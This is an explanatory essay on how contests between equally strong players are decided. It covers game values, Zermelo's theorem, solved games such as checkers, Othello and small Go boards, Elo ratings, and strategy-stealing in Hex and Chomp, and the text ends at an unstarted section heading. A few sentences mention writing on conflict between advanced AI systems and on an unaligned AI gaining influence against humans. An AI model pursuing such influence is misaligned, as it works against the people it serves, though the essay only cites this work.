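# What decides a contest between equally strong superhuman players

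## The question and the terms it needs

When players of unequal skill meet, the more skilled one usually wins. When they are equally skilled, something other than skill has to decide the result. This is hard to observe in people, who tire, blunder and never match each other exactly. It is easier to observe in chess programs. The best of them play far better than any human, and anyone can set one against an identical copy. From a *balanced opening* (a starting position that gives neither side a meaningful advantage), almost every such game is a draw. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same question about conflict in general. They want to know what would decide a struggle between two AI systems that were equal to each other and far more capable than humans.

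For one large class of games the question has an exact answer, and a small pile of counters is enough to show it.

### The value of a game

Two players start with six counters and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson starts with a 21-counter version of this game and works backwards from the end. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, that player has to leave one, two or three, and so loses. With five or six left, the player to move can win by leaving four.

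| Counters left | Player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | wins | take them all |
| 4 | loses | none |
| 5 | wins | take 1, leaving 4 |
| 6 | wins | take 2, leaving 4 |

So a pile of six is a win for whoever starts, and a pile of four is a win for whoever goes second. If neither player errs, the size of the pile determines whether the first or second player wins. The player to move loses from every multiple of four, so from 21 the only winning first move is to take one.

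Working from the end to the beginning in this way is *backward induction*, and the result it arrives at, the one that follows when both sides play perfectly, is the *game value*. Draws need only a small extension. Score a finished game +1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn it would be, according to whether that player has won, drawn or lost. The value of any unfinished position is then

v(p) = the largest −v(q) over all positions q reachable from p in one move,

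where the minus sign is there because in q it is the opponent's turn. In a game that must end, the labels spread backwards from the final positions until the starting position has one too.

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether mathematics could define the value of a chess position objectively, without relying on vague notions such as a "perfect player". Game theorists now use the name Zermelo's theorem for a result about finite games in which two opposed players take turns, nothing is hidden and chance plays no part. In any such game the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or each can force at least a draw. Chess therefore has one of these three values, even though it has far too many positions for anyone to label them all.

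Textbooks often credit Zermelo with backward induction as well. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper into English and found no such argument. Zermelo reasoned about sets of possible continuations, counted endless games as draws, and cared more about how many moves a winning player needs to win. He argued that this number never exceeds the number of positions in the game, because a player who wins after reaching the same position twice could have played the later, better move the first time. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that this assumes the opponent would also respond the same way both times. László Kalmár soon repaired the argument by showing that whoever can force a win can do so without repeating a position.

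None of this shows which of the three values chess has. Zermelo left that open, and wrote that with an exact answer chess would "lose the character of a game at all". A game is *solved* once someone has proved its value. Researchers have solved checkers, and its value is a draw.

Chess lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Seven (2026) proved in September 2026, in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, that this rule cannot take away a win a player would otherwise have. The proof needed a step beyond Kalmár's result because chess also has a fifty-move rule, which allows a draw claim after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Two positions can therefore look identical on the board but differ in how many moves remain before a draw can be claimed, and Kalmár's theorem only rules out repeating the board and the count together.

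Seven's remedy is to take each position from which a player can force a win and ask how high the count can stand with the win still available. Under the right strategy that ceiling rises with every move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move. A sequence that returned to its starting position could contain no captures or pawn moves at all, so the ceiling would have to end up higher than itself. Chess therefore has the same value with the repetition rule or without it. (Changing the fifty-move limit is another matter, and the proof does not cover it.)

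*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) complains that the repetition rule lets the side with the worse position escape with a draw it has not earned. By the theorem, repetition cannot save a lost position against a perfect opponent, so a player who draws this way either was not in a lost position or benefited from the opponent's mistake. The paper proposes counting a repetition that White completes as a loss for White. This changes the result of a repetition, so it could also change the value of the game.

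### Perfect, superhuman and equal

Zermelo's theorem is about perfect players, and no perfect player is known for the full game of chess. The terms "perfect", "superhuman" and "equal" are easily confused. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) clearly distinguishes the first two. Perfect play means choosing an optimal move from every legal position, as an exact solver would judge it. Superhuman play means doing better than people or other strong opponents do, so a superhuman player can still make many mistakes that people fail to punish. Two players are equally strong if they score the same against each other over many games, which can be true even of beginners.

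Kong and colleagues tested how far a self-taught program's play can be from perfect play. They trained a program on Connect Four, the game of dropping discs into a grid to line up four, using the method of AlphaZero, a system that learned superhuman chess and Go by playing itself. Connect Four is solved, so they could check every move against a perfect solver. The program played 60 complete games against itself, so both sides were equally strong, and every game contained at least one error. The program agreed with the solver on 78.5% of its moves, usually made its first mistake within the opening two moves, and repeatedly gave up winning positions. On positions reached by random legal moves, agreement fell to 59%. The program was a research model, not a record holder, so these numbers do not carry over to the best chess engines.

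A weakness of this kind can appear even in a simple game. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles. A complete winning method, easy enough to follow by hand, has been public since 1902. The player writes the pile sizes in binary and leaves an even number of ones in every column. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that an AlphaZero-style program had serious trouble learning Nim, and that adjusting its training settings did little to help.

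An *engine* is a program that plays a game such as chess. The way engines work explains why they can be superb without being perfect. The Stockfish project, whose free engine regularly wins the computer championships, describes the basic procedure in its FAQ. The engine explores sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, gives a numerical estimate to each position where the search stops, and works back from those estimates, assuming each side picks its best move. This is backward induction again, except that it starts from estimates partway down the tree, while Ferguson's analysis starts from finished games.

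Even at millions of positions a second, an engine that examined every continuation could search only eight to ten half-moves ahead. Stockfish therefore skips most continuations. When version 15.1 searched fifty half-moves deep, it followed an average of about one and a half of the twenty to forty moves usually available in each position. As a result, it sometimes missed a short forced checkmate that a slower, exhaustive search would have found.

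Chess has perfect players for its last stage. A *tablebase* lists the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces on the board. A game starts with 32 pieces, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) put the storage for a seven-piece tablebase at more than a hundred terabytes.

 

Stockfish 18, a top chess engine, was not perfect in practice. According to the 2026 release notes for Stockfish 19, the new version gained up to 44 rating points over Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped. A perfect player never loses a game pair, because it scores at least the opening's value for White in one game and at least its value for Black in the other, and those two values add up to an even score.

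Pairs of equally strong players can also differ in how close they are to perfect play. A tester on a computer chess forum, in the thread *HERT book is drawish*, had Stockfish 11 play itself 500 times from a set of balanced openings, and 143 games produced a winner. When Stockfish 16.1 played itself from the same set, 31 did. If those openings are truly drawn, every decisive game contains a mistake. Two perfect players would always get the value of the game, but the result between equal players who make mistakes depends on those mistakes.

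### What a rating measures

Talk of equal strength usually rests on *Elo*, the rating scale that Arpad Elo introduced for chess in the late 1950s. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the average score between them, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For players rated R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 0.76, and *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out that this is true whether the players are rated 2400 and 2200 or 1800 and 1600. The rating scale has no fixed top and no point that represents perfect play.

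Because a draw counts as half a win, draws pull every score towards 0.5 and every rating difference towards zero. In an example from Stockfish's FAQ, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is clearly the better engine, but it scores only 58.5%, which the formula converts to a lead of about 60 points. Counting only the 21 decisive games would give a lead of about 390 points.

The effect is stronger in top correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and consult engines. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games between its leading players end in draws. At that rate, a player who won all the remaining games would come out only 17 Elo points ahead. Ratings at the top stagnated, and in 2023 the correspondence federation replaced its Elo system with one of Glickman's that treats draws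 separately.

Two players can therefore have similar ratings even when one is consistently more skilled. Equal ratings also don't determine how often the players draw, since their expected score is 0.5 whether they draw every game or never draw and win half each.

### What a board game takes for granted

Zermelo's theorem gives a firm answer because games like chess are unusually tidy. Before carrying a lesson from the board to any other contest, it is worth checking which of these conditions still hold:

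- There are two sides. A third player could join one against the other.
- The moves are fixed. Nobody can introduce a new piece halfway through.
- Both players see everything, they move in turn, and there are no dice. Ferguson notes that this excludes poker and backgammon, and also rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time.
- The game has a definite end and an agreed way of scoring it.
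- The game is *zero-sum*: what one side gains, the other loses.
- The rules hand out the starting forces, and in chess both armies are the same.

The main answers to the puzzle differ largely in which of these conditions they keep. According to the answer that keeps them all, the rules decide the contest, and near-perfect equals get the value of the game. If the starting forces may differ, the larger force might win. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, an essay on war between advanced AI systems, examines how much extra material would make up for a given shortfall in intelligence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) examines the premise that humans can match, in proportion to their resources, any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) uses to gain influence. If so, each side would get a share of the future and neither would win outright.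 Where information is hidden or events are random, chance may decide the outcome. With more than two sides, the outcome may depend on who allies with whom. If the list of moves is open, the side that first invents something the other cannot counter may win.

All six assume that the two sides fight, but they might bargain instead. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* cites the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli for two conditions that must hold before rational opponents go to war: fighting would not bring overwhelming losses, and no enforceable agreement would benefit both sides.

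## The view that the rules decide: solved games

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta has a checkers program that gets at least a draw with either colour against any opponent, however intelligent. Its moves come from a proof the group completed in 2007, which contains a reply to everything an opponent might try.

The best argument for the view that the rules decide a contest between perfect players is that extra ability cannot improve a player's result against an opponent who makes no mistakes. The argument applies to every game that meets the conditions of Zermelo's theorem, but finding the result of perfect play in a particular game takes much more work.

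### The checkers proof

The project began in 1989 as an attempt to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly defeated the group's program, Chinook, in 1992, but fell ill during the 1994 rematch, withdrew, and died eight months later. Chinook was soon stronger than any living player. Nobody could say whether it was stronger than Tinsley had been, but even he could not have beaten a program that was proven never to lose.

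Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to label one by one, so the group worked from both ends of the game.

For the end of the game, they built a database, the checkers equivalent of a chess tablebase. Their program first labelled every position with one piece, which is a win for whoever owns the piece. Then it labelled the positions with two pieces. A capture from one of these leads to a one-piece position that already has a label, and endless repetition is a draw. The program went on to three pieces, then four, and so on. The group reached eight pieces in 1996, after seven years, and stopped because the remaining problem still looked too hard. When they started again in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. By 2005 they had labelled every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all, and compressed the labels into 237 gigabytes.

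Another program worked from the start of the game, with 24 pieces on the board, and built a tree of moves and replies. It repeatedly chose the position that seemed easiest to resolve among those that mattered to the proof, and passed it to a solver. The solver ran an ordinary Chinook search for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, it ran a search designed to find proofs for about another 100 seconds. At first the program treated any position that Chinook scored as clearly won or lost as settled, which gave a rough outline of a proof. It then repeatedly raised the score required to count as clearly won or lost, until no estimates remained in the proof.

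Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly. Once a line of play is down to ten pieces, the database gives the exact result, and the forward search doesn't have to work through what can be a very long ending. From one ten-piece position, forcing a win takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves.

The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one for every five million in the game. It could skip the rest because proving that a player can draw requires only one good move at each of that player's turns, whatever the opponent plays. Black moves first in checkers and has seven opening moves. The group chose one, 9–13 (the numbers are squares), and proved that Black gets at least a draw against all seven White replies. One of those replies, 22–17, also holds Black to a draw. For each of the other six opening moves, they only had to find one White reply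 that stops Black from winning. There are about 300 ways to play the first three moves, and the proof needed 19 of them.

### What a weak solution leaves out

Checkers is *weakly solved*, meaning that perfect play is known from the starting position but not from every position. If an opponent blunders, Schaeffer's program still cannot lose, but the proof may not show how to win. The proof shows only that Black cannot win after six of the possible opening moves, so some of those moves may lose.

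Tournament players find the normal start dull, so they choose the first three moves at random. The proof doesn't cover most of these openings. One that it does cover (12–16, 24–19, 9–13) is a loss for Black even if both sides play perfectly.

A game is *strongly solved* when perfect play is known from every position. Labeling a position a draw, however, doesn't show how easily a player could lose from it. In nine men's morris, players place and slide pieces to form rows of three. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that in many of the game's drawn positions, one side is a small mistake away from losing. The paper therefore looks for a strategy that keeps the draw and gives a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong. The difference between these draws matters only if players still make mistakes.

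### Othello and the newest results

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions and was the next big target after checkers. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise, up to symmetry, with 50 squares still empty, and had Edax, a strong Othello program, estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if all correct, would imply that the starting position is a draw. He confirmed all of these predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, in a search that visited 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

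Takizawa describes the result as only just meeting the standard for a weak solution. His program never loses, but it may fail to punish a blunder. He suggested calling a solution "semi-strong" if it always finds the best move, even after the opponent has erred. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives such a solution for 6×6 Othello, with exact scores that hold however one of the two players deviates.

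Researchers have continued to solve other games. Connect Four has been a known first-player win since 1988. Markus Böck's *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) adds a table of the result in every position, which took 47 hours to compute and fills 89.6 gigabytes. In *The 3 × 3 Solution to the Game of Tak*, Marrow (2025) completed an earlier solution by Joshua Achiam and showed that the first player wins wherever the opening stones go. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a game played on a board of dealt cards. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) covers a game in which players compete to complete a square. It gives a winning strategy for the first player on the 5×5 board, along with a formally verified checker that goes through every reply.

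In Go, players surround territory with stones, and the value of a board is the margin by which Black, who moves first, wins. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved two dozen small boards under the rule that no move may recreate an earlier whole-board position. Most of those boards had no proven value under that rule before.

In the table, "backward" means working from finished games, as in the checkers database, and "forward" means searching from the start.

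| Game | Year | Solved by | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1988 | Allen; Allis, independently | forward | first-player win |
| Gomoku (five in a row), no opening restrictions | 1993 | Allis | forward | first-player win |
| Nine men's morris | 1993 | Gasser | both | draw |
| Awari (a sowing game) | 2002 | Romein and Bal | backward | draw |
| Go, 5×5 | 2003 | van der Werf and colleagues | forward | first-player win, by all 25 points |
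| Checkers | 2007 | Schaeffer and colleagues | both | draw |
| Losing chess | 2016 | Watkins | forward | first-player win |
| Othello | 2023 | Takizawa | forward | draw |
| Tak, 3×3 | 2025 | Achiam; Marrow | case analysis | first-player win |
| Collapsi | 2025 | *Collapsi is strongly solved* | forward, for every deal | first-player win in 77.7% of deals, second-player win in the rest |
| Square achievement game, 5×5 | 2026 | *The square achievement game on n × n boards* | forward | first-player win |
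| Go, 4×7 with superko | 2026 | Kharma and Schintke | forward | first-player win, by 12 points |

### Why the rules do not reveal the value

The table includes both draws and first-player wins, and it is hard to predict from a game's rules which to expect. Nine men's morris is a draw, but its close relative Morabaraba is a first-player win. In Collapsi, the deal alone determines which player wins, even though the rules stay the same.

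The Go results make the point most clearly, because the game stays the same and only the board changes.

| Board | Points on the board | Black's winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 21 | 21 |
| 3×8 | 24 | 24 |
| 3×9 | 27 | 5 |
| 3×10 | 30 | 8 |
| 4×5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4×6 | 24 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 28 | 12 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 25 |
| 5×6 | 30 | 4 |

On the 3×8 board, Black wins the whole board, but with one more column Black wins by five points. A pattern that looks reliable can also fail. On boards one row high, the margins are 0, 1, 2, 2 for lengths nine to twelve and 0, 1, 2 for lengths thirteen to fifteen. If the pattern held, the margin at length sixteen would be 2, but it is 1.

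Go players usually give White some points, called *komi*, to compensate for moving second. Between perfect players on the 5×6 board, Black wins with a komi of 3.5 and White wins with a komi of 4.5, so the choice of komi determines the winner.

The rule on repetition is much less visible, but it can also matter. In 2009 van der Werf and Winands found that Black captures the whole 4×7 board and wins by 28. They used a simpler repetition rule, under which a pass lifts the ban on recapturing. Kharma and Schintke replayed the published line under superko, which forbids recreating any earlier position. They found that at move 26 White has a different move, leading to a fight in which superko forbids Black's recapture. Placing a stone anywhere else would endanger Black's own stones, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group alive. Under the older rules Black would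 recapture after the pass and take everything. With best play from the start, superko reduces Black's margin from 28 to 12. In chess, by Seven's theorem, the repetition rule makes no such difference.

### Are solved games a fair sample?

The table overrepresents small games because they are easier to solve. On Go boards with at least two rows, Kharma and Schintke found that the work needed to solve the game grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. They estimate that solving 6×6 would take at least 10¹⁴ search steps, about 50 days on one of their machines, and consider it beyond reach without a qualitative advance.

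How a game ends also affects how hard it is to solve. Checkers and losing chess force captures, which empty the board. Every move in Othello fills a square, so a game cannot last more than sixty moves. Games in which pieces can manoeuvre indefinitely without a capture are harder to solve.

Solved games are also biased towards wins, because a win is easier to prove than a draw. Proving that the first player wins takes one winning strategy, while proving a draw takes a non-losing strategy for each player. Wins in line-making games can be especially easy to prove, because the attacker makes threats and the defender has few ways to answer each one. Gomoku has far more possible positions than chess, but Allis could still solve it because most of them never arise against a good attack. If gomoku were a draw, it might well be unsolved today. Some proofs of wins need more than a series of threats.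 In the 5×5 square game, the first player's strategy needs a quiet move, one that threatens nothing, after 104 of the possible pairs of opening replies.

One way to avoid these biases is to look at families of games in which every member has been solved. *Collapsi is strongly solved* covers all 15,765,750 deals, and the second player wins roughly 3.5 million of them. Kharma and Schintke's results, together with earlier work, cover every Go board with 4 to 30 points and at most 18 columns. Of the 24 boards they solved themselves, Black wins 22, two are tied, and White, who moves second, wins none. Second-player wins are therefore common in Collapsi but absent from this family of Go boards. An argument about copying the opponent's strategy explains why the first player so often does well.

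So the proportion of draws in the table is weak evidence about whether an unsolved game is a draw, but how people chose the games doesn't affect the proofs. Together, the proofs show that perfect play can lead to any of the three values, and that a small change in the rules or the starting position can change which one.

### How close anyone is to solving chess

Nobody has solved chess as of late 2026. It has around 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Researchers working backward from the end of the game have solved positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free seven-piece tablebase. Its compressed files take up about 18 terabytes.

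Chess has about 90 times as many legal positions with eight pieces as with seven, whereas an extra piece at the edge of the checkers database multiplied the count by about nine. *Op1*, a partial eight-piece tablebase on the free chess site Lichess, reduces the number by covering only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's route to promotion. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. These positions make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach. Lichess says that the full eight-piece tablebase is "not on the horizon".

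De Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program in May 2026 that can in principle compute the full set of 8-piece tables on ordinary hardware. One of his first tables, for four knights against two rooks, took under six hours. The largest tables without pawns might take about two weeks each, and there are 2,520 tables in all. He expects the files to need 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doubts that anyone will finish before the end of 2030. He thinks the real problem is finding someone to store the data.

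A complete database of eight-piece chess endgames would still be 24 pieces short of the starting position. In checkers the gap was 14 pieces, and forced captures helped to close it. Losing chess shows how much that rule matters. It uses the same board and pieces as chess, but captures are compulsory and the aim is to lose all of one's pieces. Watkins solved it, showing that White can force a win.

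In both checkers and Othello, the number of positions the forward search visited was very roughly the total number of positions raised to the power of two-thirds. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would need about 10³⁰ positions, several hundred billion times as many as Othello required. Two games are weak evidence for this pattern, and gomoku does not fit it at all, so the estimate is only an indication of how much searching the known methods would need.

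In September 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that few chess moves are "not utterly stupid" and that the game "will be fully solved one day", like checkers. Chess.com's account replied "Skill issue". According to *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026), the account then said that there are about 40 orders of magnitude more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe, and that solving chess would mean mapping them all. Musk replied that there are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer legal positions than atoms.

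Both comparisons are about right, since one counts games and the other counts positions. But a solver does not have to examine every game or position, and the checkers and Othello proofs left out nearly all of them. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, grants Musk that only a few moves in a position are serious, but objects that "solved" has a strict mathematical meaning. The objection matters because a proof can ignore bad moves by the side it is defending but must refute every bad move by the opponent. In the Othello proof, much of the computing went into positions where one side was already clearly ahead.

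Takizawa thinks chess could be the next great game to be solved, though perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough. Most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw, largely because top engines draw so many of their games. No proof yet rules out a forced win for White, or even for Black.

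## First-player wins and the strategy-stealing argument

Nobody has found a winning method for Hex on an 11×11 board, one of its standard sizes, but a short proof shows that the first player can win there and on every larger board with equal sides. The proof is a *strategy-stealing argument*. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use the same strategy to win, which is a contradiction.

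### Nash's argument for Hex

A Hex board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells. One player, Blue, owns two opposite sides, and Red owns the other two. They take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty cell, and whoever joins their two sides with an unbroken chain wins. The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein invented the game in 1942, and John Nash reinvented it at Princeton in 1948.

One of the two facts Nash's argument depends on is that Hex can't end in a draw. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) approaches this by drawing a line wherever a blue cell touches a red one. On a full board, a line that starts at a corner, where a blue side meets a red side, always runs between blue and red. Three cells meet at each junction. Two of them are the blue and red cells the line has just run between, and the third is blue or red, so the line can continue in exactly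 one way. It can't return to a junction it has already passed, because three cells in two colours never have more than two boundaries between blue and red. It must therefore leave the board at another corner, and by then it has followed one player's stones from one of their sides to the other.

The other fact is that an extra stone never hurts its owner. The owner can follow the same plan as without it and, if the plan calls for the cell where the extra stone already sits, play somewhere else.

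Lagarias and Sleator give the strategy-stealing argument for Hex in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*. Suppose the second player has a winning strategy. The first player places a stone anywhere, imagines that its cell is still empty, and follows a mirror image of that strategy as if she were moving second. If the strategy calls for the cell she imagines to be empty, she plays in any other empty cell and imagines that one to be empty instead. She wins the imaginary game. The real board differs only by one extra stone of hers, so she wins the real game too. The players can't both have a winning strategy, so the second player has none. By Zermelo's theorem, that leaves a first-player win or a draw. Hex has no draws, so the first player has a winning strategy.

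Some openings still lose. The strategy-stealing argument allows an arbitrary first move because it assumes that the second player has a winning strategy to steal, but no such strategy exists. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that on the 8×8 board, the corner opening a1 loses, while d4, near the centre, wins. The stone at a1 doesn't hurt the first player's position, but placing it uses up a turn.

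### Chomp on a small bar

In Chomp, two players eat a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-left square is poisoned. A player picks a square and eats it along with everything below it, to its right, or both. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Backward induction settles a bar with two rows of three:

| Squares left in top and bottom rows | Player to move | Winning bite leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | loses | none |
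| 2 and 0, 3 and 0, or 1 and 1 | wins | 1 and 0 |
| 2 and 1 | loses | none |
| 3 and 1, or 2 and 2 | wins | 2 and 1 |
| 3 and 2 | loses | none |
| 3 and 3 | wins | 3 and 2 |

In Chomp, the first player wins on a two-by-two bar by eating only the bottom-right square. On larger bars that bite may lose, but the first player still has a winning move. If the second player has a winning reply to the small bite, the first player could have opened with that reply instead. Every other bite also removes the bottom-right square, so the resulting position would be the same.

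On a 3×3 bar, the first player loses if she starts by eating only the corner opposite the poison. The second player picks the middle square, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copies every bite on the opposite arm until only the poison is left. The first player can win by picking the middle square on her first move and copying bites in the same way.

Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, proved with the help of the AI model Claude that this opening wins on every square bar larger than 1×1 and on no other bar. Winning openings on other bars are much less regular. Sheiner (2026), in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, proved that every three-row bar has exactly one winning opening, settling a question open since 1974. That opening is in the second row for bars 3, 4, 6 and 8 squares long, and in the third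 row for lengths 2, 5, 7 and 9. The 8×10 bar has two winning openings, and Padhi found that the 10×42 bar has three.

### The conditions, and where they fail

Nash's argument works for any finite two-player game without chance or hidden information that meets two conditions. The game must be symmetric, so that every move and every way of winning available to one player has a counterpart for the other. An extra move must also never harm the player who makes it. The second player then has no winning strategy, so the first player can force at least a draw, as in noughts and crosses, or a win if the game has no draws.

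Chomp fails the second condition because a bad move can turn a winning position into a losing one. The proof that the first player wins relies instead on an opening move that removes a single square, which any reply would have removed anyway.

A slight asymmetry can break the argument. If a Hex board is one cell longer in one direction, the player whose sides are closer together can win even when moving second. *A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015) describes Claude Shannon's method for doing this. The player divides the cells into pairs, and whenever the opponent plays in one cell of a pair, the player takes the other.

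Misère Hex is played on the same symmetric board as Hex, but the player who connects their own sides loses, so an extra stone can do harm. Lagarias and Sleator proved that the first player wins when each side of the board has an even number of cells, and the second player wins when the number is odd. The losing player can always prolong the game until the board is full, so the result depends on who has to place the last stone.

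On an infinite board, Hex can end without a winner, so the strategy-stealing argument no longer proves a first-player win. It still rules out a second-player win. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) shows that the game is a draw with optimal play.

The strategy-stealing argument fails for chess because of *zugzwang*, a position in which a player would be better off passing but has to move. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king defends its own pawn and attacks the other. Whoever has to move must abandon their pawn, and loses. Since an extra move can lose the game, the argument can't rule out a forced win for Black from the normal starting position. The best evidence against one is White's score in high-level games, which is about 54–56% according to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*.

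Go allows passing, so if White had a winning strategy without komi, Black could pass on the first move and use it. (If White also passed, the game would end in a tie on an empty board.) White therefore can't have a forced win, which agrees with the results on the small boards that Kharma and Schintke solved. The argument fails with komi, because Black can take over White's role by passing but doesn't get the komi.

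### Finding the win in Hex

Nash's proof does not show how to play Hex. Fabiano and Hayward wrote that researchers had found every winning opening on boards up to 9×9, and four on the 10×10 board. According to *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), Hex has more positions than chess on boards of 11×11 and larger.

Henderson and Hayward found an explicit winning method for a first player who starts with (n + 1)/6 stones, rounded up, on an n×n board. That is two stones on 11×11 and four on 19×19. Nash's proof guarantees that one well-placed stone is enough on either board, but it doesn't provide a winning method.

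In 1981 Stefan Reisch proved that working out who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method becomes impractically slow as the board grows. But the hard positions in Reisch's proof are partly filled boards that good players might never reach from an empty one.

Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether finding a winning *first* move is also hard when strategy stealing guarantees that one exists. They built a larger symmetric game around two copies of a hard Hex position, so that a winning first move in the larger game would reveal who wins the original position. Finding that move is therefore at least as hard as Reisch's problem. They proved a similar result for a class of games that includes Chomp.

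Neither result shows that Hex or Chomp is hard from the normal starting position, so a fast method for playing from there might still exist. Hex has only one empty board of each size, and proving that such a sparse set of problems is PSPACE-complete would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

### Taking the advantage away

Competitive Hex players use the *swap rule*, which lets the second player respond to the first move by switching sides. Between perfect players, this means the second player wins instead of the first, even though the board and the winning condition are unchanged. Because Hex has no draws, one side has a winning position once the first stone is on the board, and the second player chooses that side. On the 8×8 board, the second player would keep their side after a1 and swap after d4.

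Real players can't always tell which side is winning, so the opener looks for a move that makes the decision whether to swap as difficult as possible. The swap rule therefore works well in practice, even though it gives the second player the theoretical win. Demer and Selinger (2025), in *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*, treat Hex with the swap rule as approximately fair, and value the first move at about half a move when there is no swap rule. In a game that allows draws, a perfect opener could choose a drawn position, if there is one, and swapping would gain nothing.

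Renju, a tournament form of gomoku, combines swapping with a restricted opening. Gomoku is a first-player win when the opening is unrestricted. Wikipedia's *Swap opening rule* describes a renju rule used at the world championships from 1989 to 1995. The first stone went in the centre, the second within the central 3×3 square and the third within the central 5×5 square. The player who placed the second stone then chose which colour to play.

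Komi allows finer control, because organisers can adjust it by a point or less. Japanese tournaments usually give White 6.5 points on the 19×19 board, and Chinese tournaments give 7.5. The half point prevents ties, so one side has a forced win under any such komi, though nobody has proved which side.

Two complaints about top-level chess are that White benefits from moving first and that too many games are drawn. An "Armageddon" tiebreak addresses both by counting a draw as a win for Black, and White usually gets more time on the clock in return. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, Black would win every Armageddon game between perfect players.

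*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* proposes a rule under which White loses if it completes a threefold repetition. This rule reduced the number of draws when Stockfish played itself from a hundred common openings. The paper also considers penalising whichever player completes the repetition, but in its simulations this increased White's advantage, because Black relies on repetition as a defence.

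The paper also reports that the one-sided rule cuts White's initial advantage from about 0.22 pawns to about 0.01. This is weak evidence because the higher figure is typical of Stockfish under the normal rules, while the lower one comes from a much less developed engine trained under the new rule. The change of engine could account for some or all of the drop. A separate test used about 10,000 positions in which a network trained on the normal rules chose to repeat. A network trained on the new rule rated them only 0.012 pawns worse for White on average.

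### Moving first outside games

Outside games, moving first might mean attacking first or deploying a new technology before a rival does. Either could be decisive, but Nash's proof gives a reason to think so only if its conditions hold, and they rarely do.

Rivals seldom start from symmetric positions, and in Hex one extra row of cells is enough to give the second player the win. An extra move can also do harm. An attack may use up forces, reveal a method that the other side can copy, or bring a third party into the conflict. Rivals also don't have to take turns, so a head start might grow into several moves or disappear before it matters.

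The word "stealing" can also mislead. In Nash's proof nobody copies a real opponent, because the stolen strategy turns out not to exist. A real rival would have to discover the other side's plan in time to use it. (Christiano borrowed the name for his premise about humans matching an AI's strategies, which needs separate support.)

A proof of who wins under perfect play can also give the wrong winner for players with limited computing power, however strong. Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which the first player sets a puzzle and the second player wins by solving it. If the second player fails, the first player must solve it or lose. With unlimited computing power, the second player always wins, because they either solve the puzzle or it has no solution and the first player fails too. With limited power, the first player can build a puzzle around a secret solution and will then almost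 certainly win. Bodwin and Grossman point out that this reversal can't happen in games like Hex, where an extra stone never hurts and moving first is preferable at any level of skill.

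## The view that the rules decide: top chess engines

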